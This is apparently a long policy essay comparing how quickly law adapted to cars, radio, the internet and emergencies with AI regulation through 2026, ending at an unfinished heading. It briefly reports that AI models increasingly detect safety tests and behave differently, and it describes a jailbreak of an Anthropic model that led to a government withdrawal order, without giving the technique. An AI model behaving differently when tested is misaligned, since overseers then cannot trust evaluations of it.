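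A narrower use can avoid much of this. The bank in the example can count payments, define a serious error and check a random sample by hand. It can keep using a dated snapshot of the model and test each replacement on the same kinds of payment. After several replacements, it would have a record somewhat like Waymo's, but only for approving payments.

Gradual release also helps. Salako and Muhammad describe a method by Peter Bishop and others in which a company begins with a few driverless cars and adds more as safe miles accumulate. This limits the damage if early confidence proves misplaced. AI agents could similarly start with a few users and low spending limits, but each stage takes time, and a model that lasts a year cannot spend many months at each one.

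Companies can also keep the safeguards stable while the models change. If a bank requires a person to approve every payment above $1,000, it can learn over several years how many errors that check catches. The bank would still need to test the check with each new model, because a better model may make mistakes that are harder for people to see.

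## How long law took to adapt to cars, radio and the internet

Americans bought cars for 70 years before Congress regulated vehicle safety. Radio went a little over six years without a workable federal law, and Congress passed its most important internet law within a year of the network's opening to commercial traffic. AI law has also come quickly, measured in years. The European Union banned some uses of AI just over two years after ChatGPT's launch, but AI had spread so fast that about a third of Europeans used generative AI that year. The older cases also show that an early law can cause problems, because legislators seldom return to correct it.

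### Cars

The Duryea brothers of Massachusetts sold the first American-made petrol cars in 1896. Cities were the first to restrict cars. In 1899, New York police arrested a taxi driver for going 12 miles an hour where the limit was 8. In 1901, Connecticut passed the first state speed limit for cars and New York State began to register them.

US states began licensing drivers early, but the requirement took half a century to reach every state. Massachusetts and Missouri required licences from 1903, although drivers did not have to pass a test (Nix, 2016, *When was the first U.S. driver's license issued?*). Rhode Island added an exam in 1908, the year Ford launched the Model T, and Pennsylvania set the first minimum age in 1909, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Missouri did not add an exam until 1952, 49 years after its first licences, according to a federal table, *Year of First State Driver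 License Law and First Driver Examination* (1997). Every state required a licence by 1954 and an exam by 1959, according to the Federal Highway Administration.

Courts dealt with badly made cars long before legislators did. In 1910, Donald MacPherson was thrown from his Buick when a wheel collapsed. He had bought the car from a dealer, and a manufacturer usually owed a duty of care only to its direct customer, under a rule that went back to an 1842 English case about a mail coach. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), New York's highest court ruled that if a product would be dangerous when badly made, and the manufacturer knows that people other than the buyer will use it, the manufacturer must make it carefully. Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that precedents from the days of the stagecoach did not fit modern travel.

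The ruling applied only in New York, and courts in Massachusetts did not follow it until 1946. It also helped people only after they had been hurt, and it set no standards for brakes or doors. Wisconsin required seat belts in new cars starting with the 1962 models. Congress passed a national safety act in September 1966, a year after Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* accused carmakers of neglecting safety. At the time, crashes were killing about 50,000 Americans a year, and about four in five households had a car.

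The law took 70 years to require safer cars, although people knew much earlier that cars killed people. For most of those 70 years, officials and carmakers blamed drivers and roads, so they tried to improve those instead of the cars.

### Radio

Congress passed the Radio Act of 1912 four months after the Titanic sank, with ships and Morse code in mind. The act required every station to get a licence from the secretary of commerce but gave him little power to refuse one, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Early Radio in the Federal Courts*.

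Commercial broadcasting began in November 1920, when the Pittsburgh station KDKA aired election results to the few people nearby who had receivers. Hundreds of stations followed, and Herbert Hoover, then secretary of commerce, tried to keep them from interfering with one another by refusing licences to some and assigning wavelengths and broadcasting hours to the others.

The courts took away Commerce Secretary Herbert Hoover's power to refuse radio licences and to set stations' frequencies and hours. In *Hoover v. Intercity Radio Co., Inc* (1923), an appeals court ruled that he had to license every applicant who met the conditions of the Radio Act of 1912, and find each one a wavelength. In April 1926, a federal court in Illinois ruled in favour of the radio maker Zenith, whose Chicago station had ignored the frequency and hours Hoover gave it, because he could not add conditions that Congress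 had not written. More than 200 new stations went on air in less than a year, according to Time's *Radio*, and many picked whatever frequency they liked.

Congress replaced the old act in February 1927, ten months after the Zenith ruling. About a quarter of American homes had a radio at the time. A new Federal Radio Commission could assign frequencies, limit power and hours, and grant licences for up to three years. Its only test for a licence was whether it served the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". The Federal Communications Commission took over this work in 1934 and later used the same broad wording to restrict contracts between networks and local stations without a new statute.

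Judges also applied older laws to radio. In 1931, the Supreme Court applied the 1909 Copyright Act to a Kansas City hotel, ruling that it performed a song in public when it relayed a broadcast to its guests' rooms. Three years later, a federal judge let a man sue a local station over a defamatory remark in a programme it relayed from New York, even though the station had no chance to stop the remark.

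One court ruling offered a possible way to solve the interference problem without Congress. In November 1926, an Illinois judge protected the Chicago Tribune's station from a rival on a nearby frequency, reasoning that the older station had earned a right to its frequency by using it. The Voluntaryist's *Chaos In The Air*, an essay opposed to government regulation, argues that such property rights were already developing and that federal law destroyed them. A single local ruling is weak evidence that these rights would have worked nationwide.

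The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1959 that the government should sell radio frequencies instead of giving them to whichever applicant officials preferred. Congress did not authorise auctions until 1993, 66 years after the Radio Act.

### The internet

Online services soon faced the same question as the Kansas City station. In 1991, a federal court ruled that CompuServe was not responsible for a libel it had never reviewed. In May 1995, a New York court ruled that its rival Prodigy could be responsible for what users wrote because it screened their messages, which made it safer for companies to remove nothing.

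Congress reversed that result in February 1996, less than nine months later. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act bars treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post, and it protects services that remove offensive material in good faith. By then, the internet had been fully open to commercial traffic for ten months, and about 16% of Americans used it.

Two more American statutes followed in October 1998, when about 30% of Americans were online. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act shields websites from copyright claims over users' uploads if the sites take the material down when the copyright owner complains. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires companies to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from a child under 13.

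The EU's broadest rules came much later. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) was adopted in April 2016 and applied from May 2018, when about 85% of people in the EU used the internet. The Digital Services Act, which makes the largest platforms assess and reduce the risks their services create, applied in full from February 2024. These rules therefore applied 23 and 29 years after 1995. The EU had earlier laws in the meantime, though. The GDPR replaced a data protection directive from 1995, and the Digital Services Act built on a directive from 2000.

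### Laws written too early

Like the Radio Act of 1912, Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 stayed in force after the technology had changed. It limited steam road vehicles to 4 miles an hour in the country and 2 in towns, and required a person to walk ahead to warn others. Parliament meant it for heavy traction engines, but its limits also applied to the first cars until 1896, when Parliament let light vehicles travel at up to 14 miles an hour.

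The US Congress made a similar mistake with email in 1986, when it required police to get a warrant for messages stored for up to 180 days but not for older ones. At the time storage was expensive, and anything left on a server for six months looked abandoned. People now keep email online for decades. A federal appeals court ruled in 2010 that the constitution required a warrant for older messages too. The House of Representatives voted to fix the law in 2016, but the Senate did not take up the bill.

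Section 230 is harder to judge because people disagree about whether it was a mistake. Congress passed it in 1996, before Google and Facebook existed. Its supporters say websites could not have hosted millions of people's posts without it, and its critics say it lets platforms profit from harm they could prevent. Congress has narrowed it substantially only once, for sex trafficking in 2018. Whole industries now depend on it, so changing it would be far more disruptive than it would have been in 1996.

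### The Collingridge dilemma and the evidence dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British academic David Collingridge explained why technologies are hard to control. A technology is easy to change early on, but nobody yet knows enough about its effects to say what should change. By the time the effects are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was leaded petrol. Carmakers had designed engines around it and refineries had invested in making it, so removing the lead meant changing both the engines and the refineries.

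Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would help much. He recommended choosing technologies and policies whose mistakes people could discover quickly and correct cheaply.

A simple calculation shows why ease of correction matters so much. Suppose a product does $1 billion of harm a year, and researchers need five years to find the remedy. Waiting costs $5 billion. Legislators could instead pass a rule now that has an even chance of preventing all the harm at no cost. If they have guessed wrong, the harm continues for the full five years, and the useless rule also costs companies $1 billion a year until somebody repeals it. If repeal takes n years, the expected cost in billions of dollars is

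0.5 × (5 + n)

Acting now is cheaper than waiting if legislators can repeal a bad rule within five years. If repeal takes 20 years, the expected cost of acting now is $12.5 billion, two and a half times the cost of waiting.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a closely related "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. Governments may entrench ineffective measures if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

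Collingridge was mainly concerned that technologies become hard to change, but the evidence dilemma also includes the risk that policies become hard to change. Waiting may not bring much better evidence about AI. Bengio and colleagues report that safety tests before release have become less reliable because models more often detect that they are being tested and behave differently.

### The pacing problem and its critics

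Scholars of the pacing problem usually say that technology improves exponentially while legislatures work at the same speed as before. Many of them favour laws that avoid technical detail. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for AI because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

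One objection is that most old law works well for new technology. The legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses argues that problems arise only where a rule rests on an assumption that new technology has made false, such as that old email is abandoned. The judge Frank Easterbrook made a similar point in 1996, when he compared "cyberspace law" to a "law of the horse". People sell horses, race them and get kicked by them, but ordinary rules about contracts and injuries cover all of this.

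Courts have begun to treat AI in the same way. In February 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger who relied on wrong advice from the airline's chatbot. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies over her son's suicide. Such claims developed from MacPherson. Neither case needed an AI statute. But lawsuits come after injuries and are poorly suited to harm spread thinly over millions of people.

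Another objection is that slow law often reflects disagreement, and that legislators can move quickly when they want to. Congress took less than nine months to respond to the Prodigy ruling and ten months to respond to the Zenith one. In both cases a court had created an urgent problem for an industry, and much of the industry wanted a law. Carmakers did not want safety standards in the 1930s, and none came for another thirty years. The rigid steering columns that crushed drivers' chests hardly changed in that time, so the pacing problem explains very little of the delay.

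It explains more where a law depends on detailed technical standards, as the EU's AI Act does.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT came out. The proposal sorted AI systems by the risk of their intended use, such as screening job applicants. A general-purpose chatbot has no single intended use, so legislators added a chapter on general-purpose models before passing the act. It entered into force in August 2024, three years and three months after the proposal.

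The table gives the dates on which the EU AI Act's main rules apply. The dates come from the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026.

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| First bans on particular uses | February 2025 |
| General-purpose models | August 2025 |
| Most other rules, and the start of enforcement | August 2026 |
| New bans added in 2026 | December 2026 |
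| High-risk systems used in areas such as hiring and credit | December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products | August 2028 |

The last two dates are postponements. The original act would have applied in full by August 2027. Companies were supposed to be able to show that a high-risk system complied by following technical standards. The Commission requested these from Europe's standards bodies in May 2023, but the bodies missed the deadline of April 2025 and a second one that August. By October 2026, they had published one standard, on quality management.

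In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for hiring and credit. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, attributes the delay to late standards and to member states' slowness in setting up the authorities that would check compliance. Parliament approved it on June 16 and the member states on June 29. It entered into force on July 27, six days before the rules would have applied, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amendment took eight months, compared with more than three years to pass the original act.

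Both supporters and critics of the act's rules objected to the delay. Peter Norwood of the campaign group Finance Watch said that people could be refused a loan because of a biased model without knowing it (Euronews, 2025). Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and complains that the amendment gave Brussels more time without fixing them.

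Besides the delay, the amendment banned AI systems that create sexual images of real people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. The European Union says it added the ban because "nudification" apps had spread since it passed the original act. The ban has applied since December 2, 2026, little more than a year after the Commission proposed the amendment. So the EU can correct its AI law fairly quickly, at least when an approaching deadline forces it to reopen the text.

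### American states and Congress

Colorado passed the first broad American AI law in May 2024, but it never took effect. The law required developers and users of AI to take care to avoid discrimination in decisions about things like jobs and housing. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked legislators to revise it before its planned start in February 2026. They could not agree on the changes and delayed the start to June, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026).

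In May 2026, Governor Polis signed a replacement for Colorado's 2024 AI law that drops the duty of care and takes effect in January 2027, according to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026). The new law still requires companies to tell people when AI is used in such decisions. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both bills, said he had been "maybe a little bit ahead" of his time (CBS News, *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026). Companies lost some of their planning work, but they avoided a law that its own supporters wanted to change.

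Other states have chosen narrower targets. Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, describes legislators returning with more limited bills after governors had vetoed or derailed broader ones. Three states now have laws for developers of frontier models:

- California's took effect in January 2026.
- New York enacted its RAISE Act in December 2025. It requires companies to report safety incidents within 72 hours, according to Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026), and starts in January 2027.
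- Illinois followed in July 2026. Its law is the first to require a yearly audit by an independent outsider, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, point out. It also starts in January 2027, but the audits begin a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

Congress has done much less. In 2025, it criminalized publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, but it had passed no major AI legislation by February 2026, according to Axios' *Democrats run on AI policy in 2026 campaigns* (2026). In June, a Republican and a Democrat drafted a bill that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By late September, the only measure with a plausible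 chance of passing before the elections concerned AI's effect on electricity bills, according to News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026).

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects state laws to keep differing but thinks a federal standard is now possible. President Trump, who has opposed state regulation of AI, can still veto any bill. States also acted on cars long before Congress did, but with AI they have had a head start of less than four years.

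### AI on the same measures

The next table compares these delays, measured from the first American car sales in 1896, KDKA's first broadcast in 1920, the internet's commercial opening in 1995 and ChatGPT's launch in 2022.

Each figure is the number of new generations since the starting date. These counts are rough because the industries have no common definition of a generation. For cars, a generation is five years, about the length of a Toyota Corolla generation. For radio, the generations are crystal sets, battery-powered valve sets and mains-powered sets, and for the internet they are dial-up, broadband and smartphones. For AI, only OpenAI's whole-number models count.

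| Law or ruling | Years | Share already using the technology | New generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| First state speed limit for cars, 1901 | 5 | About 0.1% of households | 1 |
| *MacPherson v. Buick*, 1916 | 20 | About 15% of households | 4 |
| Driver licences in every state, 1954 | 58 | About 70% of households | 12 |
| Federal car safety act, 1966 | 70 | About 80% of households | 14 |
| Radio Act, 1927 | 6 | About 24% of households | 2 |
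| Section 230, 1996 | 1 | About 16% of Americans | 0 |
| Copyright and children's privacy acts, 1998 | 3 | About 30% of Americans | 0 |
| GDPR applies, 2018 | 23 | About 85% of people in the EU | 2 |
| Digital Services Act applies in full, 2024 | 29 | More than 90% of people in the EU | 2 |
| AI Act's first bans, 2025 | 2 | About a third of people in the EU | 1 |
| California's frontier AI law, 2026 | 3 | More than half of working-age Americans | 2 |
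| AI Act's rules for hiring and credit, 2027 | 5 | Unknown | 4 (expected) |

Measured in years, AI law has come faster than almost everything else in the table. But AI spread so much faster than earlier technologies that it was already more widely used when legislators acted. The Radio Act and Section 230 each passed when no more than a quarter of the population used the technology, while California's law for frontier models took effect when most working-age adults used AI.

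If every newly named top model counts as a generation, OpenAI released 14 generations between March 2023 and November 2026, as many as cars went through in 70 years. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together have released 28 such models since the AI Act entered into force. The EU postponed its rules for AI used in hiring and credit by 16 months. At their recent pace, each company will release three to six more top models during those 16 months.

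Some laws stay current when new AI models appear. A rule that employers must tell applicants when AI screens them works the same way whichever model does the screening. Rules that refer to a technical feature go out of date faster. The AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it. Developers have since found ways to improve models by using more computing power after that training or when the model answers, so the threshold is a weaker guide to a model's abilities than it was in 2024. The Commission can change the threshold without a new act, whereas Hoover had no such power over radio rules in 1926.

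California, New York and Illinois avoid such numbers in many of their requirements. They make large developers publish a safety plan and follow it, so a company can revise its plan for each new model without waiting for the legislature to change the law. The weakness is that companies write their own plans, and until 2028 no state will require an outsider to check whether they have followed them.

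## When institutions have adapted quickly

Institutions sometimes respond to a new danger or technology within days or months. In 1933, the US government closed every US bank and began reopening them a week later. In 2020, regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccine less than eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. In most such cases, people had done the slow preparation years earlier. Governments have also acted on AI within days, but they have no agreed way to measure how dangerous a model is, and their legal authority for their boldest step is uncertain.

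The table lists seven fast responses, including one that went wrong.

| Response | From | To | Time | Legal power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank closure | Closure, March 1933 | First banks reopen, March 1933 | 7 days | Wartime law of 1917 |
| Rules for combining genes | Call for a pause, July 1974 | Guidelines, June 1976 | 23 months | None, then conditions on research grants |
| Montreal Protocol | Ozone paper, May 1985 | Treaty, September 1987 | 28 months | New treaty under a 1985 convention |
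| First HIV drug | Laboratory result, February 1985 | Approval, March 1987 | 25 months | Existing drug law |
| COVID-19 vaccines | Genetic sequence, January 2020 | First authorisation, December 2020 | 11 months | Existing emergency powers |
| COVID-19 steroid trial | First patient, March 2020 | Result, June 2020 | 3 months | Ordinary rules for trials |
| Swine flu vaccination | First cases, early 1976 | First injections, October 1976 | 8 months | Existing health powers and two new acts |

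### The banking emergency of 1933

Franklin Roosevelt became president on Saturday, March 4, 1933, after a month-long run on American banks. At 1 a.m. on Monday, he suspended all banking transactions. He cited the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, according to Financial History (2023). Federal Reserve History's *Bank Holiday of 1933* explains that the proclamation was based on drafts officials had prepared for his predecessor, Herbert Hoover. Hoover had doubted his authority to use the act and had wanted Roosevelt's public support first.

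Hoover's Treasury team stayed on to help write the Emergency Banking Act, which Congress passed on March 9. The act retroactively confirmed Roosevelt's power and let the Federal Reserve issue new currency against banks' sound assets. Officials then had only days to decide which of thousands of banks could reopen.

Within two weeks, Americans had returned more than half of the cash they had hoarded. In *Why Did FDR’s Bank Holiday Succeed?*, Silber credits the act, which in his view amounted to a full guarantee of deposits in the reopened banks. The official review of the banks may also have reassured people, and the two effects are hard to separate because the act and the review happened in the same week.

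People could not withdraw their money that week, and many banks stayed closed much longer or never reopened. Many members of Congress had no chance to read the bill before voting on it, according to Federal Reserve History's *Emergency Banking Act of 1933*. The national emergency Roosevelt declared formally remained in force until the 1970s.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow it in bacteria. In July 1974, eleven scientists led by Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues to postpone two kinds of experiment, including putting genes from cancer-causing viruses into bacteria. No law required this, but laboratories around the world complied.

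About 140 people met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed to replace the pause with safety precautions matched to each experiment's risk. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these precautions into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The NIH could move fairly quickly because laboratories already had containment methods for dangerous microbes. Scientists who broke the guidelines risked losing their NIH grants, but companies that took no federal money could legally ignore them.

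The pause and the strict early rules delayed some research on cancer viruses. They also did not satisfy everyone, and the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months while it held its own review. As research continued without the feared accidents, the NIH relaxed the guidelines in 1978 and several times afterwards, which it could do without asking Congress.

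### The Montreal Protocol

British scientists reported the ozone hole in May 1985. In September 1987, before scientists had proved that CFCs caused the hole, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. They agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s.

The Montreal Protocol was signed 28 months after the discovery of the ozone hole, but thirteen years after the first scientific warning about CFCs. Governments did much of the groundwork before the hole was discovered. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and governments signed a framework agreement in Vienna in March 1985. The agreement committed countries to share research and gave them a forum for negotiation, but it set no limits on CFCs.

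The Montreal Protocol required a scientific review at least every four years and let its members tighten existing limits without ratifying a new treaty. In 1990 they agreed to end production of the main CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 rich countries moved the date to 1996. Poorer countries had longer, and a fund that has since spent about $4 billion helped them switch. But many companies replaced CFCs with HFCs, which don't deplete the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate, and governments did not agree to cut HFCs until 2016.

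### HIV drugs

In February 1985, researchers found that AZT, an abandoned cancer drug first made in 1964, blocked HIV in the laboratory. They therefore didn't need to develop a new compound. The main trial began a year later with 282 patients. By September 1986, 19 of the 137 patients on a placebo had died, compared with one of the 145 on AZT. The organisers stopped the trial early, and the FDA approved the drug in March 1987.

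Patients kept pressing the FDA to move faster. In October 1988, about a thousand protesters surrounded its headquarters. The agency used its existing powers to give dying patients earlier access to experimental drugs, and in 1992 it created "accelerated approval". This lets a company sell a drug for a serious illness based on an early sign of benefit, such as a rise in immune cells, if it then runs a trial to confirm that patients do better. In March 1996, the FDA approved the HIV drug indinavir in 42 days. American deaths from AIDS fell by almost half the following year, as patients began taking combinations of drugs.

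The short AZT trial had not shown whether the drug helped infected people who still felt well. Many doctors began giving it to them, but a three-year European trial found in 1993 that it did not help them live longer. The high early doses also caused severe anaemia in many patients.

### COVID-19 vaccines

Companies saved most of their time by starting steps before the previous ones had ended.

| Step | Usual practice | COVID-19 vaccines |
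|---|---|---|
| Animal tests | Before human trials | Partly alongside them |
| Stages of human trials | One after another | Overlapping |
| Mass production | After good results | During the trials |
| Regulator's review | After the full application | As results arrived |
| Size of the final trial | Thousands to tens of thousands | About 30,000 (Moderna) and 44,000 (Pfizer) |
| Gap between doses | Set by the immune response | Three or four weeks |
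| Follow-up before general use | Usually six months or more | Typically two months |

The companies did not make the final trials smaller, and they could not speed up the immune response. They also had to wait for enough volunteers to catch the virus. Pfizer's main analysis counted 170 cases of COVID-19, 162 in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccinated group. Because the groups were about the same size, the vaccine's efficacy was roughly 1 - 8/162, or 95%. Those cases accumulated within four months because infections were surging. The same trial would have taken years for a rare disease.

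The FDA allowed emergency use of the Covid-19 vaccine after a median follow-up of two months, which was shorter than usual. It did so under a power that Congress had created in the early 2000s, after the anthrax attacks. It waited for about six months of data before giving full approval. Doctors found a rare inflammation of the heart only after millions of people had received the vaccine.

The research behind the vaccines was much older than the virus. Scientists had discovered messenger RNA, the molecule that carries the vaccine's instructions, in 1961. In 2005, Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed how to change it to cause less inflammation. Work on two earlier coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, had identified the protein to target and a way to hold it in the right shape. Another drug had used fatty capsules similar to those in the vaccines to carry RNA into cells. So Moderna could inject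 its first volunteer 66 days after the virus's genetic sequence was published.

The US government committed more than $10 billion to six vaccines before any had finished its final trial. A simple rule shows when such a gamble pays. Building a factory early is worthwhile if

p × m × v > (1 - p) × c

Here p is the chance that the vaccine works, m is the number of months saved, v is the value of each month and c is the cost of the factory. If a $1 billion factory saves six months and the vaccine has a 20% chance of working, building the factory early pays when each month saved is worth more than about $670 million. The pandemic was costing the United States far more than that a month. Only three of the six vaccines had reached the American public by the end of 2021, and contamination at one factory ruined up to 15 million doses.

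Treatments could be tested even faster. Britain's RECOVERY trial enrolled its first patient in March 2020, nine days after its organisers drafted the plan. By mid-June, it had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. Hospitals began using it the day the result was announced. Britain already had research nurses in its hospitals and one national health service, and its chief medical officers asked doctors to enrol patients in a few large trials. Hospitals also paused many studies of other diseases to free up staff.

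### The swine flu vaccination of 1976

In February 1976, a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of a new flu virus that seemed related to the one behind the 1918 pandemic. By late March, President Gerald Ford had announced a plan to vaccinate every American. Congress soon provided $135 million, and in August it made the government liable for vaccine injuries because insurers had refused to cover the manufacturers.

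Vaccination began in October, although the virus had not spread beyond the base, and no pandemic followed. The government suspended the programme in December, after more than 40 million people had received the vaccine. The vaccine had caused about one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis, for every 100,000 people vaccinated. Trials with several thousand volunteers were unlikely to reveal such a rare harm.

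Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the programme for the government, criticised officials for treating the decisions to make the vaccine and to use it as one. Production had to begin in the spring, but the government could have stored the vaccine and waited to see whether the virus spread. Nobody had set out in advance what evidence would change the plan.

### Conditions that recur

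Studying only fast responses can't show which conditions made them possible, because the same conditions may have been present in slow ones. Comparing them with cases that lacked one of those conditions is more informative.

Existing legal authority saved time in 1933 and 2020. As secretary of commerce in the 1920s, Hoover tried to ration radio frequencies without clear legal authority, and the courts stopped him. The biologists of 1974 had no legal power, but their pause worked because relatively few laboratories could do the experiments and most depended on the same funders. A small community that agrees on the danger can sometimes restrain itself without a law, at least for a couple of years.

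Earlier technical work is much harder to replace. In April 1984, the US health secretary hoped to have an HIV vaccine ready for testing in about two years. Governments have spent billions of dollars since then, and there is still no vaccine. HIV mutates quickly and hides in the body's cells, and no earlier research had shown how to make people immune to it.

Prior research also needs money. Canadian scientists had an Ebola vaccine that fully protected monkeys by 2005, but nobody paid for human trials until an epidemic in West Africa, which killed more than 11,000 people, was out of control. A trial that began in 2015 produced encouraging results within four months.

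A goal has to be measurable, and the measure has to be the right one. Counting deaths settled the argument about AZT. In 2021, the FDA gave accelerated approval to the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab because it cleared a protein from patients' brains, although its two main trials had conflicting results on whether it slowed their decline. The manufacturer discontinued the drug in 2024.

About twenty companies made nearly all the world's CFCs, whereas carbon dioxide comes from almost every business and household. Yearly emissions from fossil fuels rose by more than half in the thirty years after governments signed a climate convention in 1992. Substitutes for fossil fuels were also much more expensive, so the number of actors isn't the only difference. COVID-19 trials provide a closer comparison. An FDA analysis found that only about 5% of the treatment groups in trials around the world were randomised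 and large enough to give a useful answer. Many hospitals had run their own small studies instead of joining a large one.

The swine flu programme had most of these advantages, including a familiar technology, public money and a small number of manufacturers, but it had no planned point at which to reconsider. Rules designed to be revised may therefore matter most when an institution acts before the evidence is available.

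### AI safety institutes

Britain and the United States both announced government AI safety institutes in November 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's launch. The British institute grew out of a taskforce that the government had promised £100 million that spring. The American one became part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency with long experience in measurement. Neither institute needed a new law, so the governments could set them up in months.

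In exchange for that speed, both institutes went without the power to demand a model or stop its release. Anthropic and OpenAI have let the American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models before release since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank that prefers voluntary testing to licensing. The biologists' pause was also voluntary, but the laboratories that joined it were not trying to sell competing products.

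The institutes' most useful contribution so far may be having testers ready when a dispute arises. In June 2026, they had one.

### The export controls of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards against misuse and Mythos was available only to selected partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, or a way around Fable's safeguards, and the government heard about it.

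On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The government let some American organisations use Mythos again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable returned the next day (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

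The government did not publish the legal basis for its order. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks it probably relied on a 2018 export law, which lets officials impose a licence requirement immediately by sending a company a letter. Officials had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model. Just Security described the order's breadth as unprecedented.

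It is also doubtful whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. American export rules have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of online software, and the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to change that. According to a Harvard Law Review essay, the administration had also rescinded, in 2025, the rule that would have put model weights (the numbers that make up a model) on the control list. Roosevelt also stretched an old law in 1933, but Congress confirmed his power three days later, and it has done nothing similar for AI.

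David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique exposed only minor flaws. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it reported that every other model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration attack. If Anthropic's own tests are accurate, withdrawing Fable removed little risk. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked more of programmers' harmless requests.

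Because of the order, Anthropic lost 19 of the 84 days that Fable 5 was its newest top model. The order also hurt allies. The European Union had negotiated for weeks for access to Mythos and lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). An industry source quoted in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) expected foreign customers to hesitate before buying American AI.

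Officials could act within days because one company ran both models on servers it controlled. Nobody could recall an open-weight model this way, since users keep their copies. But the officials had no standard for deciding when a jailbreak is serious enough to justify a withdrawal. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google only after June 12. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easy it is to find.

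### The framework for access before release

Ten days before that order, President Trump had signed an executive order asking officials to design a voluntary testing scheme within 60 days. Under the executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough in cyber operations to qualify. Their developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the models to other trusted partners. The executive order rules out using the scheme to create a mandatory licence.

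Officials met the August 1 deadline, but the White House would not disclose what they had agreed, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). About two weeks later, the administration refused to give key documents to a non-profit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

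Thirty days is more than a third of the time OpenAI and Anthropic typically take between top models. Whether the scheme delays releases depends on how much of the testing can overlap with the developer's own final checks, just as steps in vaccine development overlapped. Officials can easily revise a secret framework when models change, but outsiders can't judge whether its thresholds make sense or it treats companies equally.

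Critics also doubt that it is voluntary. On June 26, while Anthropic's models were still restricted, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group at the government's request. The administration cleared a wider release on July 8. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the export order served as a threat to every other developer. OpenAI's reasons are not public, but it had good cause to agree to the request after seeing a rival lose its best models.

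### The UN's call for a framework within a year

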